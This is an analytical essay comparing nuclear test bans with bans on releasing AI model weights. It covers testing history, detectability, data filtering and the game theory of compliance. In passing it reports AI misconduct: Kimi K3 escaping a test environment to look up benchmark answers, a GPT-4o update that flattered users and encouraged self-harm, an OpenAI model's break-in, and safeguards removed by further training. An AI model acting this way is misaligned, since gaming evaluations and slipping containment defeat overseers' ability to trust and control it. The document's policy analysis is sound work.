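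One of those states may have tested anyway. On 22 September 1979 an American satellite recorded a double flash over the South Atlantic, the usual sign of a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere. South Africa was the first suspect, but it did not yet have enough uranium. A panel appointed by President Carter concluded that the flash was probably not a nuclear explosion, but the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency and scientists at Los Alamos disagreed. Kelley notes that the administration was under strong political pressure to reach the panel's conclusion, and says the prevailing view today is that Israel carried out a test. If so, Israel went unpunished because no government could act against a test that Washington officially doubted had happened.

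### Pokhran, 1995

In November 1995 American satellites picked up new activity at Pokhran, the site in the Thar Desert where India had exploded its 1974 device. Declassified American papers on the episode, edited by Burr (2013), show that analysts struggled to interpret the images, which one of them called "clear as mud". They saw trucks, crowds of people and cables that might connect instruments to a device in a shaft. The cables seemed to change shape from one day to the next, perhaps only because the satellite had photographed them from a different angle.

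The Clinton administration acted before it had clearer evidence. In mid-December the US ambassador, Frank Wisner, showed a satellite photograph to the principal secretary of India's prime minister, Narasimha Rao, and warned that a test would "backfire". Clinton telephoned Rao, who promised that India would act "responsibly". American diplomats also asked Japan and other allies to urge restraint. Robert Rochlin, a scientist at the US arms control agency, had written that the United States lacked the leverage to reverse an Indian decision alone and that all the major states would have to intervene together. The *New York Times* broke the story on 15 December. Washington then wanted China to calm Pakistan, in case Pakistan reacted to the news.

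By 24 January 1996 the State Department's intelligence bureau had concluded that a test was unlikely. In a cable quoted by the Deccan Herald, the bureau reasoned that a test might help Rao in the April election but would "almost certainly provoke international sanctions" and endanger his economic reforms. The bureau's analyst thought it typical of Rao to let the scientists prepare for a test without authorising one.

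Historians and journalists disagree about how much credit the Americans deserve. An earlier National Security Archive collection says that India pulled back because of American pressure. Burr thinks Rao had authorised the preparations but was never going to test, partly because he was ambivalent about nuclear weapons. ThePrint's *Pokhran anniversary* argues that Rao expected "vicious" sanctions after a test. On that reading, the economy mattered more than the telephone calls. Rao knew, even without Wisner's warning, that India's reforms depended on foreign lenders, but a joint warning from several governments would have made sanctions look more certain.

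Whatever stopped the test, the effect did not last. Atal Bihari Vajpayee, a Hindu nationalist, became prime minister in May 1996 and authorised test preparations, but his government fell in less than two weeks. That August he asked Wisner, "What if we start underground tests?" The embassy concluded from this that he favoured testing and that American arguments would not change his mind.

Using the photograph also had a drawback. According to Clark (2021), India responded to the warning by demanding to know why the United States thought it was going to test. Indian officials now knew which activities had given them away, and they used that knowledge the next time they prepared to test.

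### May 1998

Vajpayee returned to power in March 1998, and India announced nuclear tests on 11 and 13 May. American analysts did not expect them. India had concealed the work at Pokhran far better than in 1995 and had also run a deception campaign. Even so, Burr writes, satellite images could have given some warning if anyone had analysed them in time. American expectations had made the surprise more likely. Specialists at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory had a low opinion of India's abilities, and in 1996 they had attributed the pressure for a test to politicians, believing that India's own scientists knew they weren't ready.

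India claimed a total yield of just over 55 kilotons for the three tests on 11 May. Some Western scientists put it at 10 to 15 kilotons. Seismic stations abroad recorded nothing from the two small explosions India said it set off on 13 May.

It seems doubtful that Washington could have stopped India's tests if it had seen the preparations, though the EurAsian Times reports that many people believe so. Vajpayee had already ordered preparations once, his party had campaigned for a nuclear-armed India, and he could foresee sanctions as well as Rao could. Early warning would have given Clinton a chance to dissuade Vajpayee, but Vajpayee had already decided to test.

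Clinton had a chance to dissuade Pakistan, because a Pakistani test was widely expected after India's. American officials spent more than two weeks trying to prevent it. They offered to restore aid and release fighter aircraft that Pakistan had already paid for, and they warned that Pakistan would face the same sanctions as India. Clinton telephoned the prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, several times. Pakistan tested on 28 May, 17 days after India. Its economy was far weaker than India's and depended on foreign loans, so sanctions were a serious threat, but Sharif would have found it very hard to explain to Pakistanis why only India should demonstrate a bomb.

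### What the tests cost India and Pakistan

*The Status of Norms Against Nuclear Testing* (Bunn, 1999) reports broad condemnation of the tests, including by the five recognised nuclear-weapon states, the Arab League, the Organization of American States, the UN Security Council and more than three-quarters of the 61 members of the Conference on Disarmament. The Security Council demanded that both countries stop testing. It and other governments also asked them to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty as states without nuclear weapons, not to deploy any and to sign the CTBT.

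Fewer governments were willing to impose penalties. The United States stopped military exports and much of its aid, and opposed loans from the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund. Canada, Denmark, Japan and Sweden took some similar steps, but Britain, France and Russia refused to impose economic sanctions. Some developing countries, led by Egypt and Iran, would not join the condemnation at the Conference on Disarmament, and several objected that it did not also criticise the five recognised nuclear powers for failing to disarm.

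The sanctions began to loosen within months. In October 1998 the US Congress let the president waive them for a year, and Clinton soon relaxed many of them. George W. Bush lifted most of the rest in September 2001, when he wanted help from India and Pakistan after the attacks on New York and Washington. In 2008 the United States and other nuclear exporters agreed to sell India civil nuclear technology, even though it had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

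India and Pakistan declared moratoria within weeks of their tests, too early for sanctions to have done much damage. They had also already got what they wanted from testing, so they gave up little by promising to stop. The sanctions may have had more influence on their positions on the CTBT. At the UN that autumn, they said they would sign the treaty if negotiations gave them what they wanted. Neither has signed, but they have not tested again.

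China and France faced even lighter penalties for their 1995–96 tests. Bunn lists cuts in financial assistance to China, lost chances for French firms to bid for military contracts, and informal boycotts of French products. France stopped two tests short of its announced maximum, possibly because of the outcry.

India's first explosion, in 1974, had a more lasting effect, though mostly on other countries. According to an essay in Asterisk, it prompted nuclear exporters to agree on which goods should require international safeguards, and to form the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The exporters made it harder for the next country to get as far as India had. The CIA had expected ten more countries to be able and tempted to build the bomb, but only South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea did.

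### North Korea accepts the price

North Korea tested in October 2006, May 2009, February 2013, twice in 2016 and in September 2017. The UN Security Council responded to each test with new or tighter sanctions, and China and Russia voted for them.

For ten years the UN Security Council's sanctions on North Korea were fairly narrow. After the first test the council banned trade in heavy weapons and luxury goods, and after the second it widened the arms ban and called for inspections of suspicious cargo. It didn't impose broad limits on coal and other minerals until 2016. In 2017, after the last nuclear test and several long-range missile launches, the council banned most of the country's main exports, including coal, seafood and textiles. It also capped oil imports and ordered other countries to send North Korean workers home.

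The later sanctions hurt North Korea's economy. South Korea's central bank estimated that it shrank by about 4% in 2018 and that exports fell by more than four-fifths. But by then North Korea had finished its series of tests, the last of them by far the largest. Enforcement has also weakened. In 2024 Russia, which was buying North Korean weapons for its war in Ukraine, vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored the sanctions.

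North Korea has not tested a nuclear weapon since 2017, as IPPNW notes. In April 2018, while preparing to meet Donald Trump, its leader, Kim Jong Un, announced a halt, saying the tests had achieved their purpose. The next month his government blew up tunnels at the test site in front of foreign journalists. At the end of 2019 Kim said he no longer felt bound by the halt, and satellite images later showed workers reopening a tunnel.

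The sanctions may have contributed to the pause, and so may China, which dominates North Korea's trade and dislikes nuclear explosions near its border. But nothing suggests that the sanctions have persuaded North Korea to give up the bomb. In November 2026 Kim toured plants that make nuclear material and called for more weapons, days after ignoring Trump's offer of a meeting (PBS News, 2026, *North Korea's Kim vows to build more nuclear weapons*). The same month his foreign minister rejected the G7's demand for disarmament, calling it an attack on the North's "constitutional rights" (Kim, 2026, *North Korea’s top diplomat denounces G7 for demanding denuclearization*).

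Production is also growing, which doesn't require another test. The head of the IAEA told its board that North Korea had expanded an older uranium enrichment plant at Yongbyon, its main nuclear complex (Zwirko, 2026, *UN watchdog voices ‘serious concern’ over upgrades at North Korean nuclear site*). In December, Zwirko (2026, *North Korea starts large new construction project at Yongbyon nuclear complex*) described satellite images of another large facility going up beside the reactor.

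### When did pressure beforehand work?

Outside pressure seems able to stop a test only if other governments see the preparations and the state has something to lose. The table shows how each case compares with these two conditions.

| Case | Did others see it coming? | What the state stood to lose | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa, 1977 | Yes | Nuclear fuel and equipment from the United States and France | Abandoned the site and never tested |
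| India, 1995 | Yes | Loans and investment for its economic reforms | Waited 29 months |
| France, 1995 | Yes, it announced the tests | Some exports and goodwill | Tested six times |
| India, 1998 | No | Much the same as in 1995 | Tested |
| Pakistan, 1998 | Yes | Foreign loans, and the aid on offer | Tested after 17 days |
| North Korea, 2006–17 | Usually | Little at first, most of its exports later | Tested six times |

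Pressure never worked where either condition was missing. But France and Pakistan met both and tested anyway, so the two together are not enough. South Africa and India in 1995 also had no leader who had committed himself to an explosion. South Africa had no bomb fuel, and Rao was keeping his options open. Vajpayee, Sharif and Chirac had made up their minds, or believed that backing down would ruin them at home. Outside pressure seems to work best on a government that is still undecided, so it has to come early.

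Six cases are a small sample, and they leave out any government that considered testing but expected punishment and never drilled a shaft. *Asterisk* similarly argues that sanctions have a mixed record against states determined to build nuclear weapons, but that the prospect of sanctions has deterred others. The threat of punishment may therefore have prevented more tests than the table suggests, though nobody can count them.

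### Why the norm survived

In early 1999, Bunn asked whether the worldwide moratorium could survive the Indian and Pakistani tests and the US Senate's refusal to consider the CTBT. He argued that it could, because a norm can influence states even if some break it, just as laws still matter when people commit crimes. As evidence, he noted that India had called its 1974 explosion peaceful partly because it had supported a UN resolution condemning weapon tests, and that India and Pakistan both quickly promised to stop testing in 1998.

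The moratorium has lasted, though under worse conditions than Bunn hoped for. He thought its chances would be good if India and Pakistan signed the CTBT, but neither has. He also wanted the US Senate to leave the treaty pending rather than reject it, but the Senate voted it down in October 1999. Bunn worried that further tests might push South Korea, Taiwan or Japan to seek nuclear weapons. North Korea has since tested six times nearby, and all three still have none, though South Korea and Japan could rely on American protection.

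The damage stayed limited partly because a single test rarely makes restraint pointless for all other states. After India's tests, the United States still had its huge lead in test data and still benefited from Russia and China not testing. The same was true after each North Korean test. Pakistan was the exception, because India's tests removed its main reason for holding back. Pakistan's tests did not provoke others, since its only nuclear rival had already tested.

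The moratorium's survival is weaker evidence for the norm than it looks, though. The United States and Russia had little to gain from testing, whatever India did, so they might well have held back without any norm. Bunn worried more that an American test would set off a new round of testing. No major power has openly tested since he wrote, so nobody knows whether the norm would survive such a test.

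## Is a weight release as visible and as irreversible as a nuclear test?

Outsiders can notice a public weight release more easily than a nuclear test, because the developer wants people to find the files. But finding out what the model can do is much harder than estimating a test's yield, and some transfers of weights never become public. Neither act can be undone, but a developer gives up more control by releasing weights than a state does by testing a weapon. A released model becomes less important over time, however, as better models appear and defences improve.

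### What outsiders can see

Most developers publish their weights on Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. The page for Kimi K3, a model the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched in July 2026, gives the developer's name and the model's size (2.8 trillion parameters, or weights), and links to a licence and a technical report. Anyone can learn who released the model by reading the page, whereas detecting an underground nuclear test can require seismometers.

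An uploader could use a false name or relabel someone else's model. But *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes statistical tests that can show whether two models have a common origin by comparing their weights.

However, nobody can determine a model's abilities just by inspecting its weights. Testers have to run the model on problems, and the result depends heavily on which problems they choose. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested K3's hacking skills. CAISI (2026) reported a score of 32% on a benchmark built from 41 flaws in part of Google's Chrome browser. K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running any code the attacker chooses, while the most capable models achieved it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

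Moonshot's own test requires the same outcome, but it uses flaws in other software, such as the Linux kernel, and gives the model a hint. K3 solved 33.3% of those tasks, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). So K3 scored zero on one test and a third on the other, though both measure much the same skill.

In *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*, Hall cites Hanna Foerster, a computer scientist at Cambridge, who places much of the danger in the software around a model. This software can turn a chatbot into an agent that runs code and acts by itself, and people can keep improving the software long after the weights are released.

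Users can also train a released model further, and K3 shows how much difference this can make. In October 2026 Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro, which is K3 with a lot of extra training. It scored 81% on the company's hacking test, and a version that Moonshot trained without removing any hacking material scored 90.5%. Everyone who had downloaded K3 over the summer already had the starting point for that improvement, although very few had the computing power to repeat it. A yield estimate also leaves things unknown, such as whether the warhead would fit on a missile, but the yield of an explosion doesn't increase after the test.

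Few developers test how dangerous others could make their models before releasing them. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported training it for harmful tasks as a test before release.

### Transfers that nobody announces

Weights can also change hands without a public release, and outsiders may then see nothing at all.

| Route | Who gets the weights | Do outsiders find out? |
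|---|---|---|
| Public release | Anyone | Within hours |
| Leak posted online | Anyone | Usually within days, though the origin may be unclear |
| Theft | The thief, and anyone the thief shares them with | Perhaps never |
| Private transfer | A government, customer or partner | Only if someone talks |
| Distillation | Nobody, but a rival reproduces some of the abilities | Rarely with proof |

A privately transferred model can leak. The French developer Mistral had given some customers an early model, and in January 2024 an employee of one customer posted a copy online. People argued for days about what the model was until Mistral's chief executive confirmed the leak.

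In distillation, a developer trains its model on the outputs of someone else's. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of doing this with Fable, a closed model from the American company Anthropic. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that K3's poor hacking results fit the accusation. This is weak evidence, because a developer that had little hacking data would get similar results. A ban on publishing weights would not affect distillation, because the copier doesn't need the weights.

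Nobody has measured how much of the total risk comes from these other routes, and the share depends on whose misuse is the concern. Criminals and amateurs can rarely break into a well-defended AI company, so public releases are probably their main source of models without working safeguards. A rule about public releases would cover much of the risk from these groups but do little about a powerful state, which might steal the weights, receive them from a domestic company or train a similar model itself.

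The nuclear test bans have the same gap. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan secretly sold uranium enrichment technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya, and Libya also received a bomb design. These transfers involved no explosion, so no test ban applied to them. Governments relied on export controls, inspections and spies instead. AI developers would similarly need good security, whatever they agreed about releases.

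### Warning signs before a release

Satellites gave governments weeks of warning before the nuclear tests that South Africa planned in 1977 and India planned in 1995. The closest AI equivalent to preparing a test is a large training run, which needs a data centre that satellites can also see. But an image of the building doesn't show what the computers inside are doing or whether the developer will publish the weights, since the same training can produce a hosted model or an open-weight one.

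K3.1 Pro would have been especially easy to miss. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as a further-trained version of K3, so there was no training from scratch to detect. Governments also struggle to find out what hardware a developer has. In July 2026, the month K3 launched, the White House accused Moonshot of using Nvidia chips that American export rules ban it from having.

Moonshot itself gave the better warning. On 23 October it made K3.1 Pro available through its apps and servers and promised to release the weights by 4 November. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported on 5 November that the weights were on Hugging Face. Outsiders therefore had up to 12 days to use the model before they could download it.

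Moonshot had launched K3 the same way on 16 July, with the weights due by 27 July. AISI and CAISI published their assessment on 23 July. They found that K3 took over a small, weakly defended simulated company network in one of ten attempts, and that its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The assessment made no recommendation about the release, and TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* confirms that Moonshot later published the weights.

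A short hosted period gives only limited warning. The way Moonshot hosted K3 let the two institutes run only some of their tests. People who reach a model through its developer's servers generally can't alter the weights either, so they can't find out what a determined user could turn it into. Unless the developer gives them a private copy early, they can find out only after the release, when it is too late to prevent anything. Developers can also skip the hosted period and publish the weights on the day they announce the model.

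Constantin recounts that K3 drew attention in August for escaping from a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. By then the deadline for releasing its weights had passed. A company that discovers this kind of behaviour in a hosted model can still withdraw the model.

### What happens to the copies

In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of LLaMA, its new language model, only to researchers who applied and agreed not to use them commercially. About a week later, someone posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan. People shared them over BitTorrent, which lets users download pieces of a file from one another, so there was no central copy to delete.

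Meta sent takedown requests, and some websites removed copies or download tools, but the files kept circulating. Within weeks, programmers had the smaller versions of LLaMA running on ordinary laptops, and a Stanford team had published instructions for turning the model into a chatbot for less than $600. Stanford soon withdrew its public demonstration, citing costs and safety, but the instructions stayed online. In July Meta released the next version openly.

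An official release spreads further, since nobody is trying to stop it. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, then restored the earlier version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. Transformer reports that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss with the safeguards removed have appeared since its release.

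Websites that host models can delete the worst ones, but Casper and colleagues note that these sites have trouble reliably identifying models that break their rules. Licences are no more dependable. *Beyond the Binary* mentions allegations that people used Meta's models for Chinese military purposes, which the licence prohibited.

Takedowns would still somewhat limit access to a model as large as K3.1 Pro. Even compressed to four bits per weight, its files would take up about 1.4 terabytes. That fits on a cheap disk, but running the model requires a server with several expensive chips, so most people would use it through a hosting company. If the big hosts all dropped it, casual users would lose access. This would require companies in several countries to cooperate, and some are instead supporting these models. Dell lists K3 as compatible with one of its servers, and Huawei has announced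 support for K3.1 Pro on its own chips. Anyone who already had a copy and the hardware could also keep running the model.

The safeguards inside a model don't last either, because users can train them away. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, explains that safety training often suppresses abilities without removing them. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, testers describe recent open-weight models as largely unimpeded by safeguards. Some harm is already visible. According to Casper and colleagues, modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for producing synthetic images of child sexual abuse.

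### Removing dangerous material before training

If people can strip out a model's refusals, a developer might do better to keep the model from learning dangerous things, usually by filtering the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed material on biological threats from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. According to the summary in the forum post *Open-weight AI models are unmonitorable, unguardrailed, and getting very good*, the filtered models scored close to chance on questions about biological threats and kept their general abilities. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

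O'Brien's team then tried to reverse the effect by training the models on about 300 million tokens (word fragments) of the missing material. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that the models remained resistant. But Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, treat the same amount of training as roughly enough to restore the lost ability, and estimate that it would cost less than $100. On either reading, filtering is inexpensive to attack, though it lasts much longer than ordinary safety training, which a few hundred steps of further training can undo.

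Data filtering may protect larger models better. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used it to remove medical knowledge, a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their largest filtered models performed on medical text as if trained with 1/7,000 of the computation.

Maiwald and colleagues tested how well this protection lasts, using models that learn patterns in proteins instead of text. They left viral proteins out of the training data for models ranging from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. The larger models lost more of their ability with viral proteins, and all of them handled other proteins about as well as before. Further training on the missing data then restored nearly all of the lost ability for about $80 or less.

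That cost rose faster than the size of the model. The 3-billion-parameter model needed roughly 50 times as much computation to recover as a model one-twentieth its size. K3.1 Pro is almost a thousand times larger than the 3-billion-parameter model, so filtering might be a serious obstacle at that scale, but the experiments did not test models anywhere near that size. The $80 also excludes the cost of finding the right data. Most protein data is public, but governments or laboratories might be able to restrict data in other fields. The tests also measured how well the models predicted features of proteins, not whether they could help anyone cause harm.

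Another weakness of filtering is that users can supply the missing information themselves. Casper and colleagues point out that O'Brien's filtered models could still answer questions about biological threats when given a relevant textbook or paper. They also find that filtering seems to work for whole scientific fields but not for general tendencies such as toxicity, and that one attempt with gpt-oss was ineffective.

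Hacking is particularly hard to filter out of training data because it overlaps so much with ordinary programming. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot noticed its model getting better at exploiting software flaws as training continued, although the company had not set out to teach this. Moonshot traced the improvement to security-related text in the general training data and to security exercises in a later stage, where the model practises tasks and learns from its successes. It removed both, kept the ordinary coding tasks, and compared the results on its own test.

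| Model | Hacking tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |

The removal doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. But it cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement over K3, and the released model is still very good at breaking into software. This was a weaker form of filtering than O'Brien's, because Moonshot started from K3 and so kept whatever K3 had already learned. Stricter filtering would have required training a new model from scratch, which would have been far more expensive and might also have removed some useful coding ability.

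Moonshot deserves credit for publishing the comparison, which few developers do. Anyone with the hardware can now test the released version, but checking the 90.5% figure would require the more dangerous version, which nobody outside the company has.

### What each act leaves behind

An atmospheric nuclear test leaves radioactive debris that nobody can gather up, but the debris decays at a known rate. Iodine-131 has a half-life of eight days and is almost gone after three months. About a fifth of the strontium-90 from 1963 remains. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of 24,000 years. Weights don't decay, so a copy made in 2050 will work exactly as well as the original if somebody has kept the files and has a machine to run them.

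A test also gives the tester lasting data, and rivals can collect a little of it. When China tested its first bomb in 1964, American scientists analysed the debris and learned that the bomb used uranium, not the plutonium they had expected. But a rival with such clues still needs nuclear fuel, factories and years of work to build a bomb, whereas someone who downloads a model has the finished product and needs only computers to run it.

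Both acts also make it easier for others to follow. India's 1998 tests prompted Pakistan's, but the chain ended there. The effect of weight releases can keep building, because developers judge new models against those already available, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. According to Maier, Moonshot does not want open weights to extend what AI can do in hacking, and defends K3.1 Pro on the grounds that it trails closed models that have been public for at least three months. It could also have pointed to V4.1-Flash, which did better on its hacking test. Each release raises the baseline for the next, so a series of developers could take small steps that each seem reasonable and end up releasing a model that none of them would have released in a single step.

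The danger from any particular model does tend to shrink, though. AISI treats the months between a closed model and an open-weight one of similar ability as time for defenders to prepare. If they use the closed model to find and fix flaws in their software, the open-weight model will have fewer left to exploit. Released models can also help defenders directly. Hall reports that Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model to investigate a break-in by an experimental OpenAI model in the summer of 2026, because commercial American models had refused to analyse some of the malicious code.

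How quickly the danger shrinks depends on the field. A company can send users a fix for a browser within days, but the control systems of a factory or a water plant may go without updates for years. Defences against biological weapons improve more slowly still, since they depend on measures such as vaccines and the screening of DNA orders. A model that could help someone make a dangerous pathogen would remain just as useful for that purpose after much better models had replaced it for everything else.

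## Can a ban work when one violation may be enough?

If many developers can publish a dangerous model, at least one will probably break a ban within a decade, even if each is very likely to comply. The nuclear testing moratorium survived the Indian, Pakistani and North Korean tests because the major powers still gained from not testing. A ban on releasing weights has less room for failure because copies from a single violation stay available to everyone. It may still be worth having, since a delay of months or years gives people time to prepare, but the value of that time depends on the threat.

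### When restraint pays

Political scientists have long asked how states can cooperate when no government above them enforces their promises, a debate that Fearon, in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, summarises. A common tool is the repeated game, in which the same parties face the same choice again and again and can respond to what the others did before. In a simple version, a party holds back if

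G ≤ p(C + δL/(1 − δ))

- G is what the party gains by breaking the rule once.
- p is the chance that the others detect it.
- C is the immediate penalty if they do.
- L is what the party then loses in each later period because the others respond, for example by breaking the rule themselves.
- δ (delta), a number between 0 and 1, is the weight the party gives to a loss one period from now compared with the same loss today.

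The last term adds up the future losses, which are δL in the next period, δ²L in the one after, and so on. They total 9L if δ is 0.9 and L if δ is 0.5. The table shows the largest gain a party would pass up when the immediate penalty, C, is 1.

| Situation | δ = 0.9 | δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Certain detection, costly response (p = 1, L = 2) | 19 | 3 |
| Unlikely detection, costly response (p = 0.1, L = 2) | 1.9 | 0.3 |
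| Certain detection, mild response (p = 1, L = 0.1) | 1.9 | 1.1 |

A violation that everyone sees but hardly anyone responds to tempts a patient party as much as one with a 90% chance of going unnoticed.

The United States would lose a lot by testing, because its rivals would probably respond with their own tests and learn more from them. An AI developer that publishes weights is almost certain to be detected, but other developers have no good way to punish it. They could publish their own weights in response, but most of the harm would fall on the public, and the first developer could download the rival models and learn from them, which no state can do with another state's warhead.

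Releases made in response do create competition, but a company that gives its model away may make its money elsewhere. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists among the motives for openness big companies' desire to "commoditize their complements", which means making whatever customers need alongside their own product as cheap as possible. A company that sells cloud computing can gain from any free model, including a rival's, so its L could even be negative.

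Closed developers would also hurt themselves if they responded to a violation by releasing their own weights. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up* discusses how capable open models could be disastrous for the leading labs' profit margins, so a threat by those labs to give away their best models is hard to believe.

Shared goods often have this problem. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, note that free riding threatens cooperation on trade less than cooperation on climate change. A country can respond to a broken trade deal by raising tariffs on the violator alone, but it can answer pollution in kind only by polluting too, which hurts everyone. Weight releases are more like pollution, because answering one release with another would also hurt everyone.

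With L near zero, the condition becomes G ≤ pC, so the immediate penalty alone must outweigh the gain. The Montreal Protocol, which phased out the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, aimed trade sanctions at countries that stayed out or did not comply. Anomaly (2009), in *Book Review*, notes that the chemicals also had fairly cheap substitutes, so countries gained little by refusing.

### The most optimistic developer decides

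A ban has to satisfy that condition for every developer, and the developers may not agree that a release would do harm. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) study what happens when any one of several well-meaning actors can do something that affects them all. Many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia in 1859, but it took only one landowner, Thomas Austin, who thought a few rabbits "could do little harm".

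In this model, N actors each estimate the value of an action, and each estimate equals the true value plus a random error. If the action is harmful, each actor has some chance q of wrongly thinking it beneficial. When the errors are independent, the chance that at least one actor goes ahead is 1 − (1 − q)^N. If the errors follow a bell curve and the true harm equals one standard deviation of the errors, q is about 16%, so a single actor would usually get it right. With four actors, the chance that somebody acts is about 50%, and with twenty it is 97%. The group goes wrong even though nobody in it is selfish or biased, because the action goes ahead whenever the highest estimate is positive, even if the average is negative.

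Companies also have private reasons to release. If each actor in the model gained half a standard deviation for itself by acting, its chance of acting, q, would rise to 31%, and the chance that at least one of four actors acts would be 77%.

The same formula gives the chance that a ban breaks. In the table, each developer has an assumed 2% chance per year of publishing a banned model. This number is an illustration, not an estimate of any real company's behavior.

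| Developers | Chance of a release in one year | In ten years | Average wait for the first release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 64% | 10 years |
| 10 | 18% | 87% | 5 years |
| 20 | 33% | 98% | 2½ years |

For a 90% chance that twenty developers all comply for ten years, each developer's chance of a release in any given year would have to be about 0.05%, or one in 1,900.

These figures hold only if developers decide independently, which is unrealistic because they read the same research, watch one another, and in several cases may answer to the same government. If twenty developers always made the same choice, they would act as a single developer, with a 2% chance of a release each year and 18% over ten years. In a milder case, each year has a one-in-ten chance of being a "bad year", when every developer has a 20% chance of releasing, and nobody releases in other years. Each developer's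 average chance is still 2% a year, but the chance of at least one release drops to 10% a year and 65% over ten years. The releases would come in clusters, with about four in a bad year.

A developer's choices are also correlated from one year to the next. If a few developers are determined to release and the rest never would, nearly all the risk comes in the first year and later years add little.

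Actors who know about the curse can partly correct for it by asking why nobody else has gone ahead. In one version of the model, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that each of two actors should act only if its estimate of the action's value is at least 0.54 standard deviations above zero. With four actors, the threshold rises to one standard deviation. The forum post *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that actors who allow for their own fallibility largely escape the problem. That would help with a developer that is well-meaning and overconfident, but not with one that releases for profit.

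Bostrom and colleagues also recommend deferring to the group, for example through a vote. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to pause recombinant DNA research until they could discuss its safety together, and the pause held until they met at Asilomar in February 1975. But Bostrom and colleagues concede that history may not favour such deference, because mavericks and whistleblowers have often done good. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* takes up that point. This history is a fair reason to be suspicious of broad bans on openness, but a weaker objection to banning only the few models that could cause very large-scale harm, since a good record with ordinary releases is little evidence about such models.

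The unilateralist's curse also works in reverse, when any one actor can block something. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of treaties that need every signatory's ratification. A similar rule has kept the CTBT out of force, and an AI agreement with such a rule could fail before it took effect.

### Mutual restraint with a weakest link

The economist Scott Barrett devotes a chapter of his book *Why Cooperate?* (2007) to "mutual restraint", meaning benefits that states supply by not doing something. AI Impacts (2016) reproduces his table of global public goods, which includes test bans and the non-use of nuclear weapons in this group. According to the table, mutual restraint needs no financing but is difficult to enforce, and states rely on treaties, norms and customary law.

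Barrett puts disease eradication in another group, "weakest link" goods, where the result depends on whoever does least. A virus that survives in one country can spread again to all the others. A ban on weight releases has the same weakness, even though it resembles mutual restraint. If nine developers hold back and a tenth publishes an equally dangerous model, the restraint of the nine protects nobody. With nuclear testing, partial restraint still helps, because each state that refrains reduces the number of tests and gives its rivals less reason to start.

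This difference affects what an agreement needs. In Barrett's scheme, weakest-link goods sometimes require cost-sharing, as when rich countries help pay for vaccination in poor ones. By the same reasoning, it might be cheaper to compensate the developer that would lose most from a ban than to threaten that developer.

Anomaly objects that Barrett stretches the idea of a public good to cover things that not everyone considers good, such as a ban on therapeutic cloning. The same objection applies to a ban on releasing model weights. Hardly anyone wanted fallout in their milk, but many people want open models, so a developer that broke the ban might believe it was helping the public.

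### How many developers, and how far behind?

In April 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) put models from six companies within eight points of one another on its index of general ability. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had the best closed models, and Moonshot, Xiaomi and DeepSeek had the best open-weight ones. Meta, Alibaba, Z.ai and Amazon have also produced strong models in 2026, so at least ten developers are near the front. Several of them routinely publish weights, so the chance that each will do so in a given year is currently close to 100%. The 2% figure could apply to them only under a ban they took seriously. No such ban exists, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that Washington debated one in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

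The number of developers able to reach any given level of danger also keeps rising. In 2025, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that models small enough to run on consumer hardware match the best AI models from a year or less before. Smaller models are also cheaper to train, so dozens of companies may be able to build in a few years what three can build this year. By comparison, only eight states are known to have tested a nuclear weapon in eighty years.

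How soon open-weight models reach a given level depends on how far they trail closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) finds when a public closed model first matched each open-weight model's score on a general index. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. By 3 December it was still the best open-weight model, so the lag had grown to 93 days. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) makes the same kind of comparison for hacking, as does AISI.

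| Measurement | Ability | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Amazon Ergo | 6 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Best available, average since January | 4 months |
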